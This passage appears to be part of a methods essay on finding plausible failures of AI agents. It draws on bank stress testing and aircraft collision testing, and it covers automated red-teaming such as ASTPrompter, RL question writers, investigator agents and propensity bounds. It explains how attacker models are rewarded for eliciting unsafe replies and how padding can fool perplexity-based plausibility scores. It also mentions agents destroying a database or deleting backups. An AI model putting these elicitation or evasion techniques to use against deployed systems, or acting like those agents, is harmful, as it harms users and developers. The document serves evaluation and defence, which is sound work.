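In practice the tester adds information when drawing up the list of operations. If "refund" is one of five equally weighted operations, it gets 20 percent. If the tester splits it into full refunds, partial refunds and store credit, there are seven operations, and refunds get 43 percent even though nothing about the customers has changed.

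The choice of constraint matters even more for rare events. Suppose the shop knows that no refund is below 10 euros and that the average is 40. The maximum-entropy distribution is then exponential, and the probability of a refund above 2,000 euros is e^(−66), or about 10^(−29). Suppose the tester instead constrains the average logarithm of the amount, which is natural if people think of prices in proportions, and sets the geometric mean to about 21 euros. The result is a power law that also has an average of 40 euros, but about one refund in 1,170 exceeds 2,000 euros. A plausibility floor would therefore exclude refunds this large under the exponential distribution but probably admit them under the power law.

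This kind of error is hard to detect before launch, but a single refund of 2,000 euros after launch would be enough to discredit the exponential version. Maximum entropy seems safest for filling in details that other methods leave open, such as how a known share of refunds is spread across product types, and least safe for deciding how rare an extreme is.

### Staged release

A developer can also collect the missing record by releasing the new permission in steps. The shop might first let the agent propose refunds for an employee to approve, then let it pay up to 50 euros for 1 percent of customers, and then raise both limits. At each stage, the tester re-estimates w and P_new from the real tasks in the logs. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) suggested a simple version of this record-keeping, building usage meters into a product to count commands or transactions.

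The tester can combine the new data with the earlier estimate instead of replacing it at once. If the tester estimated that refunds would make up 3 percent of tasks and gives that estimate the weight of 200 observed tasks, it counts as 6 refunds in 200. A pilot with 60 refunds in 1,000 tasks then gives a combined estimate of (6 + 60) / (200 + 1,000), or 5.5 percent.

The tester can also use a pilot to estimate how much is missing from the list of classes. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the share of future tasks that belong to unseen classes is roughly the number of classes seen exactly once divided by the number of tasks in the pilot. If 30 classes appeared once each in 10,000 tasks, about 0.3 percent of tasks in the next batch will be of a new kind. The tester can reserve that much probability for situations outside the list. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, so it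 can't be used to predict what customers will do after the limit rises from 50 euros to 500.

Pilots are biased because people who join early are often keener or more skilled than those who join later. Limits on the permission also change behaviour, since a fraudster has little reason to bother with an agent that can pay at most 50 euros. Either error would appear as a jump in some class's share from one stage to the next, which is a good reason to compare the stages rather than pool their data.

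A pilot without breaches is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. Strigini and Littlewood show that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, software that has run for some time without failing has only a 50 percent chance of running that long again without failing. If the agent handles 10,000 refunds without a breach, the shop can claim only a 50 percent chance that the next 10,000 will also have none. Staged release also always needs one of the other methods as a starting point, because its first stage begins before there are any data.

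### What incident databases can check

It is tempting to take the probabilities from public databases of AI incidents, which draw largely on news stories and submissions from readers. They contain real failures, often with some description of the circumstances. But the number of reports about a situation is a product of three things:

reports = exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure is reported

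The reference distribution needs the relative exposure of each situation, but the number of reports in a database is the product of exposure, failure rate and the chance that a failure is reported. Suppose a database holds 90 reports of wrong refunds to private customers and 10 of wrong refunds to business customers. If agents handled 9 million private refunds and 10,000 business refunds, private refunds are 900 times as common, although they have only 9 times as many reports. Reported failures per task are 100 times as frequent among business customers. Nobody could work out either ratio from the reports alone. The chance of a report also varies, because a journalist will write about a chatbot that insults a famous customer and ignore one that pays out 15 euros too much.

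These biases hardly matter for checking coverage. A single well-documented incident proves that a situation can occur, so a reference distribution that gives it a probability of zero is wrong. A tester can check whether any proposed distribution includes conditions like the code freeze in the Replit incident or the shortened history in the OpenClaw incident. This test works best if the team builds the distribution before reading about the incidents. Otherwise the team will include every published case, and the test won't reveal what else is missing.

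Passing the check is weak evidence that the probabilities are right. A distribution that assigns a code freeze a probability of one in a billion covers the Replit case, but any sensible probability floor would still exclude that case.

### A likelihood for geopolitical shocks

Banks face the same difficulty with wars and blockades, which are too rare and too varied to count. The ECB avoided it by comparing only the economic shocks with history, but this lets a bank pair statistically ordinary numbers with a story that doesn't fit them. The ECB found that some simulations had no clear connection to the bank's most important and geopolitically exposed portfolios.

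*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* does assign a likelihood. It replaces the events with an existing index that counts newspaper articles about war, terrorism and international tension. The index goes back a long way and has a value for every period, including quiet ones. The paper combines this index with ordinary economic variables, sets today's conditions as the zero point, and assumes that all the variables jointly follow a normal distribution, with a covariance matrix estimated from past data. The likelihood of a scenario then depends only on its distance from today's conditions, so there is no need to estimate a separate probability for a war.

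The paper scores a scenario by the probability of drawing one at least as far away. For a normal distribution over the index and one economic variable, the score is e^(−d²/2) at distance d, or about 1 in 3,000 at a distance of 4. If the paper's alternative, a Student's t distribution, replaces the normal one, the search returns the same scenario, but with six degrees of freedom and the same covariance the score is 1 in 125. A bank whose past data are too thin to distinguish the two distributions can therefore still identify the scenario in which it would fail, but its estimates of how likely anything that remote is will differ by a factor of 24.

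The method assumes that newspaper coverage tracks the risk that matters to the bank, and that the relationship between tension and the economy will hold in the next crisis as it did in the past. The index reduces all tension to one number, so a blockade and a terrorist campaign that get the same amount of coverage count as the same shock. The method also uses a normal distribution, which is smooth, although the paper describes geopolitical shocks as arriving abruptly and shifting conditions from one regime to another. The paper leaves regime changes for later work. It contains no empirical application, so there is no evidence yet of how well the scores match events.

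The paper fixes several levels of the index, for committees that think in terms of mild, moderate and severe tension, and finds the most likely economic conditions that would cause a breach at each level. A red team could usefully treat w the same way. It would assume that refunds make up 0.1, 1 or 10 percent of tasks and report the most likely breach for each, without settling which figure is right.

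The substitution itself may also work for some new permissions. The shop's old logs contain refund requests that the agent had to pass to staff, and their number probably rises after a failed delivery or a faulty batch. These requests could stand in for refund tasks, much as newspaper articles stand in for wars. The tester would have to assume that customers won't ask differently once the agent can approve refunds, which is doubtful.

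### Using a set of distributions

These methods will rarely agree, and there is no need to choose between them. Suppose the tester is worried about refunds requested by someone other than the account holder, and the agent wrongly pays 5 percent of them. With invented numbers, the sources might give this:

| Source | Refunds as a share of tasks | Share requested by someone else | Share of all tasks | Breaches per million tasks |
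|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff records | 4% | 0.5% | 1 in 5,000 | 10 |
| Online refund form | 1.5% | 0.1% | 1 in 67,000 | 0.75 |
| Expert panel | 3% | 1% | 1 in 3,300 | 15 |

Two sources put the class above a floor of 1 in 10,000, and the online form puts it below. Under a cautious rule, the tester would include a class in the search if any distribution in the set puts it above the floor, and then report the whole range, here from 0.75 to 15 breaches per million tasks. Checking the listed distributions is enough, because any weighted average of them gives a share between the lowest and the highest. If a breach is serious across the whole range, the shop can postpone deciding which source is best. If it is serious only under the expert panel's distribution, the shop can begin a pilot by measuring the class's actual share of tasks.

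Grundke and Pliszka (2015) used such a set in *A macroeconomic reverse stress test* to look for the most likely way for a stylised bank to exhaust its capital. They had only 28 observations of US data, so few that single years mattered. Without one extreme year in each of three series, statistical tests would no longer have rejected a normal distribution. They therefore ran the search under six models that differed in their economic indicators, tails and forms of dependence. For a bank with weaker borrowers, all six pointed to an economic downturn and a larger gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

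The sizes varied more across the models. In the four models that used GDP, the fall in GDP ranged from 0.02 to 0.9 percent. Across all six models, the probability of the most likely scenario ranged from about 2 to 24 in a million. Grundke and Pliszka say that these probabilities have no absolute interpretation, partly because they depend on how finely the search divides up the possibilities. The results were therefore robust about the direction of the danger but not its probability, and a red team that works from little data should probably expect the same.

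A tester who has only one distribution can draw a set around it. One way is to include every distribution within a given relative entropy of the reference, often called a ball. Hur (2025), in *Robust Stochastic Outperformance under Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity*, uses the fact that the distribution in the ball which moves most probability into or out of an event has the exponential form that Breuer and Csiszár derived for losses. If p is the event's probability under the reference, the highest probability q in a ball of k nats is the larger solution of

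q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] = k

If an event has a reference probability of 1 in 100,000, even a small ball of 0.01 nats allows its probability to rise to q = 0.00226, or about 1 in 440, a more than 200-fold increase. This is because relative entropy averages the departure over the whole distribution, so a huge proportional change to the probability of a very rare event hardly affects the average.

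A different set limits the density ratio, so that no scenario may become more than, say, ten times as likely as under the reference. The same event can then rise only to 1 in 10,000. The two limits behave in opposite ways:

| Probability under the reference | Highest within 0.01 nats | Highest with a tenfold cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 14.5% | 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 440 | 1 in 10,000 |
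| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 640 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ball constrains common events tightly and rare ones very loosely. It gives almost the same upper limit to events with probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, so a plausibility floor applied to that limit would do little to separate them. The tenfold cap keeps the limits for rare events proportional to their original probabilities, but it allows a situation that makes up a tenth of all tasks to become the only one. The cap is probably the better choice for a red team interested in rare breaches, and it is also easier to explain, since it means "we may be wrong by a factor of ten about any scenario".

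The last row matters most for new permissions. Neither limit can raise a probability of zero, so a wider set around the old logs will still exclude the refund tasks. The tester has to give those tasks some probability, through w and P_new, before drawing a set around the result. For events that combine several uncertain conditions, the tester also needs a range for how strongly the conditions go together, since multiplying their separate shares can give a badly wrong estimate.

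### Whether the numbers only hide a judgement

A sceptic could say that all this is guesswork presented as precise numbers, because somebody chose the list of operations, the experts, the constraints and the width of the set. A red teamer who says "I think customers will try to get refunds on other people's orders" is at least open about relying on judgement. If the same opinion is presented as "1 in 5,000", a manager may mistake it for a measurement.

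Much of this is true. In the maximum-entropy example, changing a constraint that most readers would skip raised a probability from 10^(−29) to 1 in 1,170. Unless someone else examines the stated distribution, a person who wanted to keep large refunds out of the test could do so through the choice of constraint, without calling them implausible.

The usual reply is that people can dispute a stated probability, vary it and later score it. As a precedent for disputing one, Musa and Ackerman describe software acceptance tests in which the buyer draws the test runs at random from a profile that buyer and supplier have agreed on. Their interests are opposed, so each has a reason to look for omissions that favour the other. A red team inside a company has no such opponent by default and would need to give someone that role, perhaps the staff who handle refunds now. Varying the numbers is easier,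 and Grundke and Pliszka's six models show that it can separate a firm conclusion from a fragile one. An unstated judgement can't be varied this way because nobody knows what assumptions it rests on.

The reply is only half right about scoring. Suppose the team forecast that 3 percent of tasks would involve refunds, a critic said 10 percent, and 80 of the first 1,000 tasks did. A standard score adds up the logarithms of the probabilities each forecast gave to what happened. The critic's forecast scores 27 nats higher, which means the outcome was hundreds of billions of times as probable under it as under the team's. A thousand tasks are therefore more than enough to show which forecast was better.

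Now suppose the dispute is whether a class of scenario makes up 1 in 100,000 tasks or 1 in 10,000. If it doesn't occur in the first 1,000 tasks, the lower forecast leads by only 0.09 nats. It would take tens of thousands of tasks to learn much, and the shop will have launched the agent long before then. Probabilities near a plausibility floor are therefore the slowest to correct from experience, and they also determine which scenarios enter the search.

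A tester can partly check the estimate for a rare class by building it from common parts. For example, estimates of the share of requests that are refunds, the share of those requested by someone else and the share handled at night can each be scored within weeks, even if the estimate for the combination can't. If the estimates for the parts prove accurate, there is more reason to trust the combined estimate, although how to combine them is still a judgement. An estimate for a rare class with no common parts largely can't be checked, so a tester can honestly report only an order of magnitude and the name of the person who chose it.

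## Searching for likely failures

A reference distribution gives the plausibility of a scenario, but the tester still has to find the scenarios that cause a breach. Testers usually do this with a program that proposes a scenario, runs the system on it, scores the result and uses the score to choose what to try next. The score has to reflect both harm and plausibility, and how it combines them affects which failures the search can find.

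### A floor or a penalty

With a hard floor, the search rejects every scenario below the plausibility floor and ranks the rest by harm. With a weighted penalty, it rejects nothing and ranks every scenario by a single score:

score = harm + γ × log plausibility

The logarithm is more negative for rarer scenarios, so the weight γ sets how much extra harm makes up for a loss of plausibility. If γ is 0, the search returns the most harmful scenario it can find, however strange, while a very large γ makes it return the most ordinary one, which is probably harmless. The tester has to find a useful value in between, usually by trial and error.

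Sometimes no value works. Suppose an agent that issues refunds sometimes pays the wrong person, and the search has found three classes of scenario that don't overlap (the numbers are invented):

| Class of scenario | Share of tasks | Failure rate | Breaches per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund request | 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 10 |
| Refund on an order placed from a shared account | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 30 |
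| The same, during a payment outage and in a mix of two languages | 1 in 10 million | 90% | 0.09 |

If harm is the failure rate and plausibility is the share of tasks, the rarest class gets the highest score for any γ below about 0.065. Above that value, the ordinary request scores highest. The shared account never does, although it causes the most breaches. On a graph of failure rate against log plausibility, it lies below the straight line between the other two classes, and a weighted sum cannot select such a point. A plausibility floor of 1 in 100,000 does select it, as does a search for the most common class with a failure rate above 1 percent.

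The two-factor bank example doesn't have this problem because its loss is linear and its factors are normally distributed. Changing γ moves the result smoothly along one line, and γ = 1 gives the most likely breach, (1.5, 1.5). We have less reason to expect such smooth behaviour from AI agents, which can fail abruptly when one condition changes.

A penalty does have a practical advantage when a learning program runs the search. A floor rejects slightly implausible and absurd scenarios alike, so the program gets no signal about which way to move, whereas a penalty ranks them. A sensible compromise would be to search with several penalty weights, keep every failure found, and then apply the floor to all of them. Keeping only the top scorer from each search could lose the shared account again.

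### Near collisions in the air

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable way a system can fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. They looked for likely failures because a tester can almost always force some failure, for instance by having an oncoming car swerve into a self-driving car's lane too late for any system to respond.

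The search chooses a disturbance xₜ at each time step t, such as a turn by one of the pilots. The reference distribution gives the probability density of that disturbance in the current state sₜ. The aim is to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … , provided that the encounter ends in a breach.

A reinforcement-learning program pursues this aim through a reward with three parts:

- At each step before the end, it receives log p(xₜ | sₜ). The sum of these logarithms is the logarithm of the product above.
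- If the encounter ends in a near collision, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If the encounter ends safely, it loses points in proportion to the aircraft's closest distance.

The distance penalty lets the program learn from near misses before it has caused any failure. If the bonus is large enough, the program prioritizes causing a failure over plausibility, so it returns the most likely failure or the closest thing to it that it can find.

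Lee and colleagues took the aircraft's starting positions and the pilots' ordinary manoeuvres from a statistical model fitted to radar data from across US airspace. They searched 100 two-aircraft encounters with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial encounters and runs more simulations on the promising branches. The search found a near collision in 18 of the encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found no near collisions.

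The search steered both aircraft towards near collisions, so the 18 percent is not a failure rate. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters without such steering, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision about once in 5,700.

Lee and colleagues inspected the failures and found some that were even rarer in reality than their model implied. In these, one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards the other as they were about to pass. Real pilots receive an earlier warning of nearby traffic, which makes such blunders less common, but the simulator left out its effect. A search for likely failures tends to find dangerous events whose probability the reference distribution overstates. A red team could make a similar mistake by simulating users who never read an agent's confirmation messages.

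Other failures were more useful. In one encounter, three aircraft received instructions to climb at the same rate, which kept them at similar heights as they converged. The development team already knew of this rare problem and was working on it.

Lee and colleagues also searched for likely encounters in which ACAS X fails and its predecessor, TCAS, does not. They simulated the two systems side by side and rewarded the search for a failure with ACAS X and a safe outcome with TCAS. From 2,700 starting positions, the search returned 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed. With the roles reversed, it returned 39 on which only TCAS failed. An AI developer could use this method to look for plausible tasks that a new model gets wrong and the old one gets right, although both models would need many runs of each task.

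*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to driving. It replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The new search found more probable failures with less computation. The paper's plans for further work include more realistic pedestrians and a tighter definition of failure.

### ASTPrompter

The closest precedent for a plausibility-constrained search on language models is a direct descendant of this work. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, replaced the aircraft with a conversation. One language model, the attacker, writes a passage a after the earlier text s, and the model under test continues with a reply s′. The attacker's reward is

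R = α × unsafe(s′) + ζ × unsafe(a, s′) + γ × log p(a | s) / length(a)

The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 supplies both unsafe scores, one for the reply alone and one for the passage and reply together. The last term is −γ times the log perplexity that the model under test assigns to the attacker's passage.

Training starts from a harmless Reddit comment. The attacker, a copy of the model under test, writes two continuations, and the tested model replies to each. The program ranks the two continuations by reward, then repeats the process from both branches until each conversation has three rounds. It then trains the attacker to prefer the winner in each pair, keeping the tested model fixed, and collects new pairs from the improved attacker.

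These are the main results on Llama 3.1 8B, with γ = 0.25. A reply counts as unsafe if Llama Guard assigns "unsafe" a probability above 50 percent.

| Source of the attacking text | Mean log perplexity | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0% |
| Attacker fine-tuned on RealToxicityPrompts | 3.53 | 7.4% |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method | 4.42 | 5.7% |
| Attacks written by people | 4.28 | 3.0% |
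| Untuned copy of the model | 3.07 | 2.6% |

ASTPrompter caused unsafe replies about five times as often as the best baseline, and its text was only slightly less predictable. Hardy and colleagues also varied γ between 0 and 1 and found that attackers aimed mostly at harm wrote less predictable text. But for every method in the comparison, the more predictable passages succeeded most often, so causing harm and writing predictable text conflict only partly.

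Hardy and colleagues describe their prompts as 2.1 times more likely to occur than earlier ones. That figure matches the per-token difference from AdvPrompter, which would compound to a factor of about 3 million over a 20-token passage. By the same arithmetic, untuned text is about 1.8 times as probable as ASTPrompter's text per token and about 160,000 times as probable over 20 tokens. They write that the attack causes "almost no change to perplexity", which is fair for the average token but not for whole passages.

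ASTPrompter also changed the objective used in the aircraft version, which puts finding a failure first and plausibility second. It trades harm off against plausibility, so the search isn't strictly for the most likely breach. If α is 1, the reply term alone rewards making a safe reply unsafe by enough to offset an increase of 4 in log perplexity, which would take ordinary text well into gibberish. The average stayed much lower, but the least predictable passage reached 7.55. The ζ term may also reward the attacker for being offensive itself, and the strategies the attacker learned included sexual content and profanity.

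The tested models are old and small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and they only continue text because nobody had trained them to act as assistants. The results come from one random seed, and a separate table in the paper gives the same pairing of models a mean unsafe score of 0.23 instead of 0.43. ASTPrompter shows that the search can work, but its 39 percent figure can't be used to predict how a current assistant would behave.

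### Whose expectations count as plausible

The reference distribution in ASTPrompter is the tested model's own prediction of what comes next, which can differ a lot from what its users write. In the table above, human-written passages have a log perplexity of 4.28, while text from the untuned model has 3.07. The people were trying to provoke a chatbot, so their messages were not typical, but a plausibility floor that rejected passages with a log perplexity above 4 would still have excluded the average human-written attack and admitted the average machine-written passage.

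The plausibility standard also changes with the model. In Hardy and colleagues' transfer tests, text from the attacker trained against Qwen 7B had a mean log perplexity of 1.17 when scored with Qwen and 2.50 when scored with Llama. The conversations were not identical, but a gap this large would make it hard to apply one plausibility floor to both models. Retraining could cause a worse problem. If a developer trains a model on more polite text, the model may assign rude messages a lower probability even though its users are as rude as before. The search would then avoid rude messages just when the developer wants to know whether the new model handles them well.

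When an agent writes part of a scenario itself, such as a conversation summary that it later acts on or a plan, the tested model is the right source of probabilities because they describe how that text arises. For messages from users, a better source would be a separate model trained on real messages and held fixed while the tester compares systems. The query generator in abstractive red teaming comes close to this, but the tester would still need to count how common each class of request is.

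### Training a model to find failures

Reinforcement-learning red teaming is older than ASTPrompter, and it keeps questions plausible with a relative-entropy penalty like the one in finance. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, tested a 280-billion-parameter chatbot. They first asked a language model to continue a list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million questions, 3.7 percent drew a reply that a classifier labelled offensive. They then fine-tuned the question-writing model on the questions that had drawn offensive replies and trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for drawing offensive replies and penalizing its relative entropy from the fine-tuned model.

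With a penalty weight of 0.4, the questions were about as effective and varied as those that paid human adversaries wrote. When the weight was lowered slightly, to 0.3, more than 40 percent of the questions drew offensive replies, but the set came close to repeating a single test. The word "invisible" appeared in 78 percent of the questions, as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

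The training penalty keeps the questions close to those produced by a model that Perez and colleagues had already trained on failures. This helps keep the language fluent and varied, but it does little to make the questions resemble what users ask. The penalty would be a more meaningful plausibility constraint if the starting model were trained on a representative sample of users' messages.

Perez and colleagues trained their question writer for one kind of harm. An investigator agent instead takes a description of any behaviour as input and writes a prompt to cause it, so one round of training can serve many searches. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained such a model with separate weights for variety and plausibility:

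objective = success + β₁ × variety − β₂ × implausibility

Success is the average log probability that the tested model assigns to the desired reply. Variety is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which is higher when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts. Implausibility is the average negative log probability that the tested model assigns to the prompts.

If both weights are 1, the best possible investigator writes each prompt with probability p(prompt | reply). This is the reference distribution conditioned on the breach, which also minimises relative entropy when every scenario must end in a breach. In theory, an investigator can therefore return all the likely causes of a failure in their natural proportions, which is more useful than returning only the most likely one. But in one of their main experiments, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1. This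 favours variety over plausibility, so the prompts probably don't occur in their natural proportions.

Rare failures are also hard to search for, because almost every prompt gets a safe reply and therefore the same reward, which leaves the investigator with nothing to learn from. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, introduced the *propensity bound* to deal with this. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as sampling replies from an altered model that misbehaves more readily, then adjusting the reward for how likely the original model would have been to give those replies.

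It is easy to see why this gives a lower bound. For a fixed prompt, let p(y) be the probability of reply y under the original model and q(y) its probability under the altered one. Let b(y) be the grader's score between 0 and 1. Because the logarithm is concave, the original model's average score r satisfies

log r ≥ Σ q(y) [log b(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)]

If every reply from the altered model is a breach with a score of 1, the right-hand side is −D(q‖p). The bound is then the inequality D(Q‖P) ≥ −log P(B) from the finance case, applied to replies instead of scenarios.

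Suppose the relative entropy is 10 nats for one prompt and 8 for another. The failure rate is then at least 1 in 22,000 for the first and 1 in 3,000 for the second. Running each prompt 100 times would probably produce no failures, but the bounds give the investigator a reason to prefer the second. A low bound doesn't show that a prompt is safe, because the altered model may phrase its harmful replies in ways the original never would, even if the original often fails with different wording.

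According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce used the bound on Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found models encouraging self-harm after ordinary-seeming prompts. Burzyński and colleagues later trained investigators with the bound. These did poorly on single behaviours but well when they learned several related ones together.

The bound concerns P(breach | scenario) and leaves P(scenario) unknown. Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce says in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that these searches find situations that may cause a behaviour but don't show how likely those situations are in real use. An investigator trained with the bound therefore needs a reference distribution from elsewhere.

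Most of these methods also write only one message, but many agent failures depend on a longer history. *BLOOM-WILT* searches for realistic examples of rare misbehaviour over several turns, without fine-tuning or access to the model's internals. It starts from the premise that automated auditors are inefficient at finding failures unless they optimise for them.

### How a search goes wrong

The question writer that kept asking about invisibility is an example of collapse, in which a search finds one weakness and keeps exploiting it. Li and colleagues also saw this when some of their investigators learned to ask the model to repeat the desired words. After preference training, the investigator's entropy fell from 0.90 to 0.40, although its average success improved.

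To counter this, they trained a series of investigators and penalised each new one for prompts that the earlier ones were likely to write. The combined set had an entropy of 1.43, and its best prompts worked better than those of the collapsed investigator. However, the penalty may make prompts less plausible. In a related experiment, an example prompt from the third round was full of misspellings, as one might expect when a search rewards prompts for being different.

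Perez and colleagues measured collapse by how many word sequences the questions share. This measure can miss that two prompts exploit the same weakness in different words. A more direct check is to remove the suspected cause, such as invisibility, from a sample of failing prompts and run them again. If the failures mostly disappear, the tester can count the prompts as one finding, ban that element, and restart the search.

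A search can also return fluent requests that hardly anyone would make. Li and colleagues tried to get a model to make false claims, including that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. One successful prompt was a first-person account by someone who had just been bitten, and the model continued the story. Most people who write that prompt probably want fiction, so the reply isn't a false belief in any useful sense. By contrast, a curious person could easily ask how matadors provoke bulls, and that question led the model to repeat the myth about the colour red.

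Log perplexity won't reliably separate these two cases, so the tester should look for matching requests in a fresh sample of real use. If none turns up in a million randomly chosen requests, that class makes up less than about 3 in a million requests, with 95 percent confidence. Outside testers rarely have such a sample, but they may get a summary of one. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic scanned users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce used the patterns to make simulated users more realistic in a study of more than 50,000 conversations about mental health crises. A red team could check its findings against the same kind of summary.

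Other searches exploit errors in the grader. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) presents over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six recent open-weight models. An early version of its grader counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm, and the paper reports that automated searches often exploit such errors. In each round, a person labelled transcripts that a search had found, and a language model revised the grading rules wherever the grader disagreed with the person. The rounds continued until the grader consistently matched the person's labels. A red team that revises its rules this way should regrade its old results and have people check a sample from the final search, which may have exploited a new error.

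An attacker can also fool the plausibility score. Log perplexity is an average, so they can hide a strange request by adding a long passage that repeats one sentence. A tester can catch this by scoring each part of the message separately and flagging unusually low values as well as high ones. Rescoring the results with a model the search never used would help expose subtler tricks.

Even with a perfect grader, a search can select scenarios that failed by chance. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios 20 times each, and every scenario has a true failure rate of 1 percent. About 17 will fail at least twice and so appear to have a failure rate of 10 percent or more. Testers should therefore discard the runs that led to a scenario's selection and estimate its failure rate from new ones. Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many new replies to estimate the rates in their catalogue, which ranged from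 about 1 percent to nearly every reply. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues also take explicit measures against circular analysis, the use of the same data both to choose a result and to measure it.

A search that finds nothing is the hardest to interpret. When Lee and colleagues' program returned an encounter without a near collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the program had missed it. Li and colleagues tested their search on 4,096 texts, each of which the model was known to produce after a particular opening, and checked whether it could find an opening that worked at least as well. A red team could similarly plant a weakness in a copy of the agent, such as skipping confirmation whenever a folder's name contains a date. If the search can't find that weakness in the planned number of runs, finding no others is only weak evidence that none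 exist.

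## Deciding how improbable is too improbable

A tester who borrows a plausibility floor from banking will probably set it far too high. A bank considers what could happen to it within a year, so if it ignores events less likely than once in a thousand years, they will probably never happen to it. But a chatbot faces a new scenario in each conversation, and over a billion conversations, a class of scenarios with a probability of one in a thousand comes up about a million times.

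### Counting failures instead of years

For an AI system, the tester needs to know how many failures to expect over its exposure, the number of conversations or tasks it will handle in the period considered:

expected failures = exposure × class probability × failure rate

If a class of situations has a probability of 10^(−8) per conversation and a failure rate of 20 percent, a developer whose system handles a billion conversations should expect the class to come up about ten times and the system to fail in about two of them. Few people would call a one-in-100-million situation plausible, but the developer still can't leave it out of the search. A shop whose agent handles 100,000 tasks a year can, even if it uses the same model, because it would encounter the class only about once in a thousand years.

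The expected number of failures differs from the probability of at least one. If failures are independent and the expected number is m, that probability is 1 − e^(−m), or 86 percent for the two expected failures above.

Agents often violate the independence assumption. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing the next n independent tasks without a failure, and it excludes agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools. Dependence doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it can greatly change the chance of at least one. A corrupted shared folder might cause 200 failures in one year out of a hundred and none in the other 99. That also averages two a year, but the chance of a failure in any given year is 1 percent.

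A company could still adopt a bank's standard if it converted the units. To keep the chance of a particular breach below one in a thousand over a billion conversations, it would need to keep the product of class probability and failure rate below 10^(−12). That is far too strict for most harms. A company can usually detect a rude reply and correct the cause, so only the conversations before the fix count towards the exposure that matters. Some harms cannot be repaired, which is the main reason to let the floor depend on severity.

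### A floor that falls as harm rises

A fixed floor applies the same minimum probability to every class. A severity-dependent floor starts from the number of failures the company would tolerate:

floor = tolerated failures / exposure

This formula assumes that every scenario in the class ends in a breach, since nobody knows the failure rate before the search. For a billion conversations, with invented tolerances, it gives these floors:

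| Harm | Tolerated failures | Floor on class probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rude reply | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Private data revealed | 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| Customer database destroyed | 0.01 | 1 in 100 billion |

A fixed floor of 1 in 100 million would suit only the middle row. The tester would spend effort on rude replies from classes up to a thousand times too rare to matter. The search would also leave out a class just below the floor, even though that class could destroy almost ten customer databases.

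A fixed floor is simpler than a severity-dependent one, and a manager can't exclude an awkward class by downgrading the harm. The severity-dependent floor also requires probabilities that nobody can measure and that a tester can estimate to an order of magnitude at best. Still, a roughly correct floor seems better than an exact one that is a thousand times too high for the worst harms. A company could limit manipulation by using three or four severity levels and assigning harms to them before the search begins.

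Somebody can get around either kind of floor by splitting a class that is above it into fifty narrower ones that are all below it. Even without bad intent, many rare classes can add up to a large share of use. The tester should therefore report the total probability of everything the floor excludes. If that total is 2 percent, the search has ignored 20 million of the billion conversations.

### Catastrophes without precedent

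A more basic objection is that any floor discards unprecedented catastrophes. A reference distribution built from chat logs before agents had access to databases would have given the Replit incident a probability of zero, so lowering the floor wouldn't have kept it in the search. If a harm is so severe that the company tolerates almost no risk of it, the severity-dependent floor also falls towards zero and stops limiting the search.

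One reply is to reserve perhaps a fifth of the runs for a search without a plausibility floor, and to report its results separately. As Jones and colleagues point out, an optimised search can find behaviours too rare to occur in practice, and it can also miss real ones. If the report mixed both kinds of finding, a manager could use one outlandish example to dismiss the rest.

A separate list is also easy to ignore, as bank managers before 2008 ignored scenarios they thought implausible. The tester can make it more useful by naming, for each finding, the condition that would have to become common before the failure mattered. For example, if the agent deletes the backups when it manages two companies' accounts at once, the developer knows to watch for that condition when sales staff propose a new product. Sometimes the developer can also remove the danger without knowing its probability, for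 instance by denying the agent permission to delete backups.

The reply therefore works fairly well for a known harm with unprecedented causes, but much less well for a harm nobody has imagined, because both searches will miss an outcome that nobody thought to define as a breach.

### From a breach to its rate

As with the near collisions of ACAS X, the share of breaches in a search is not a failure rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that finding an input that causes a failure in red teaming doesn't show how often that failure occurs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) accordingly separates estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they look like.

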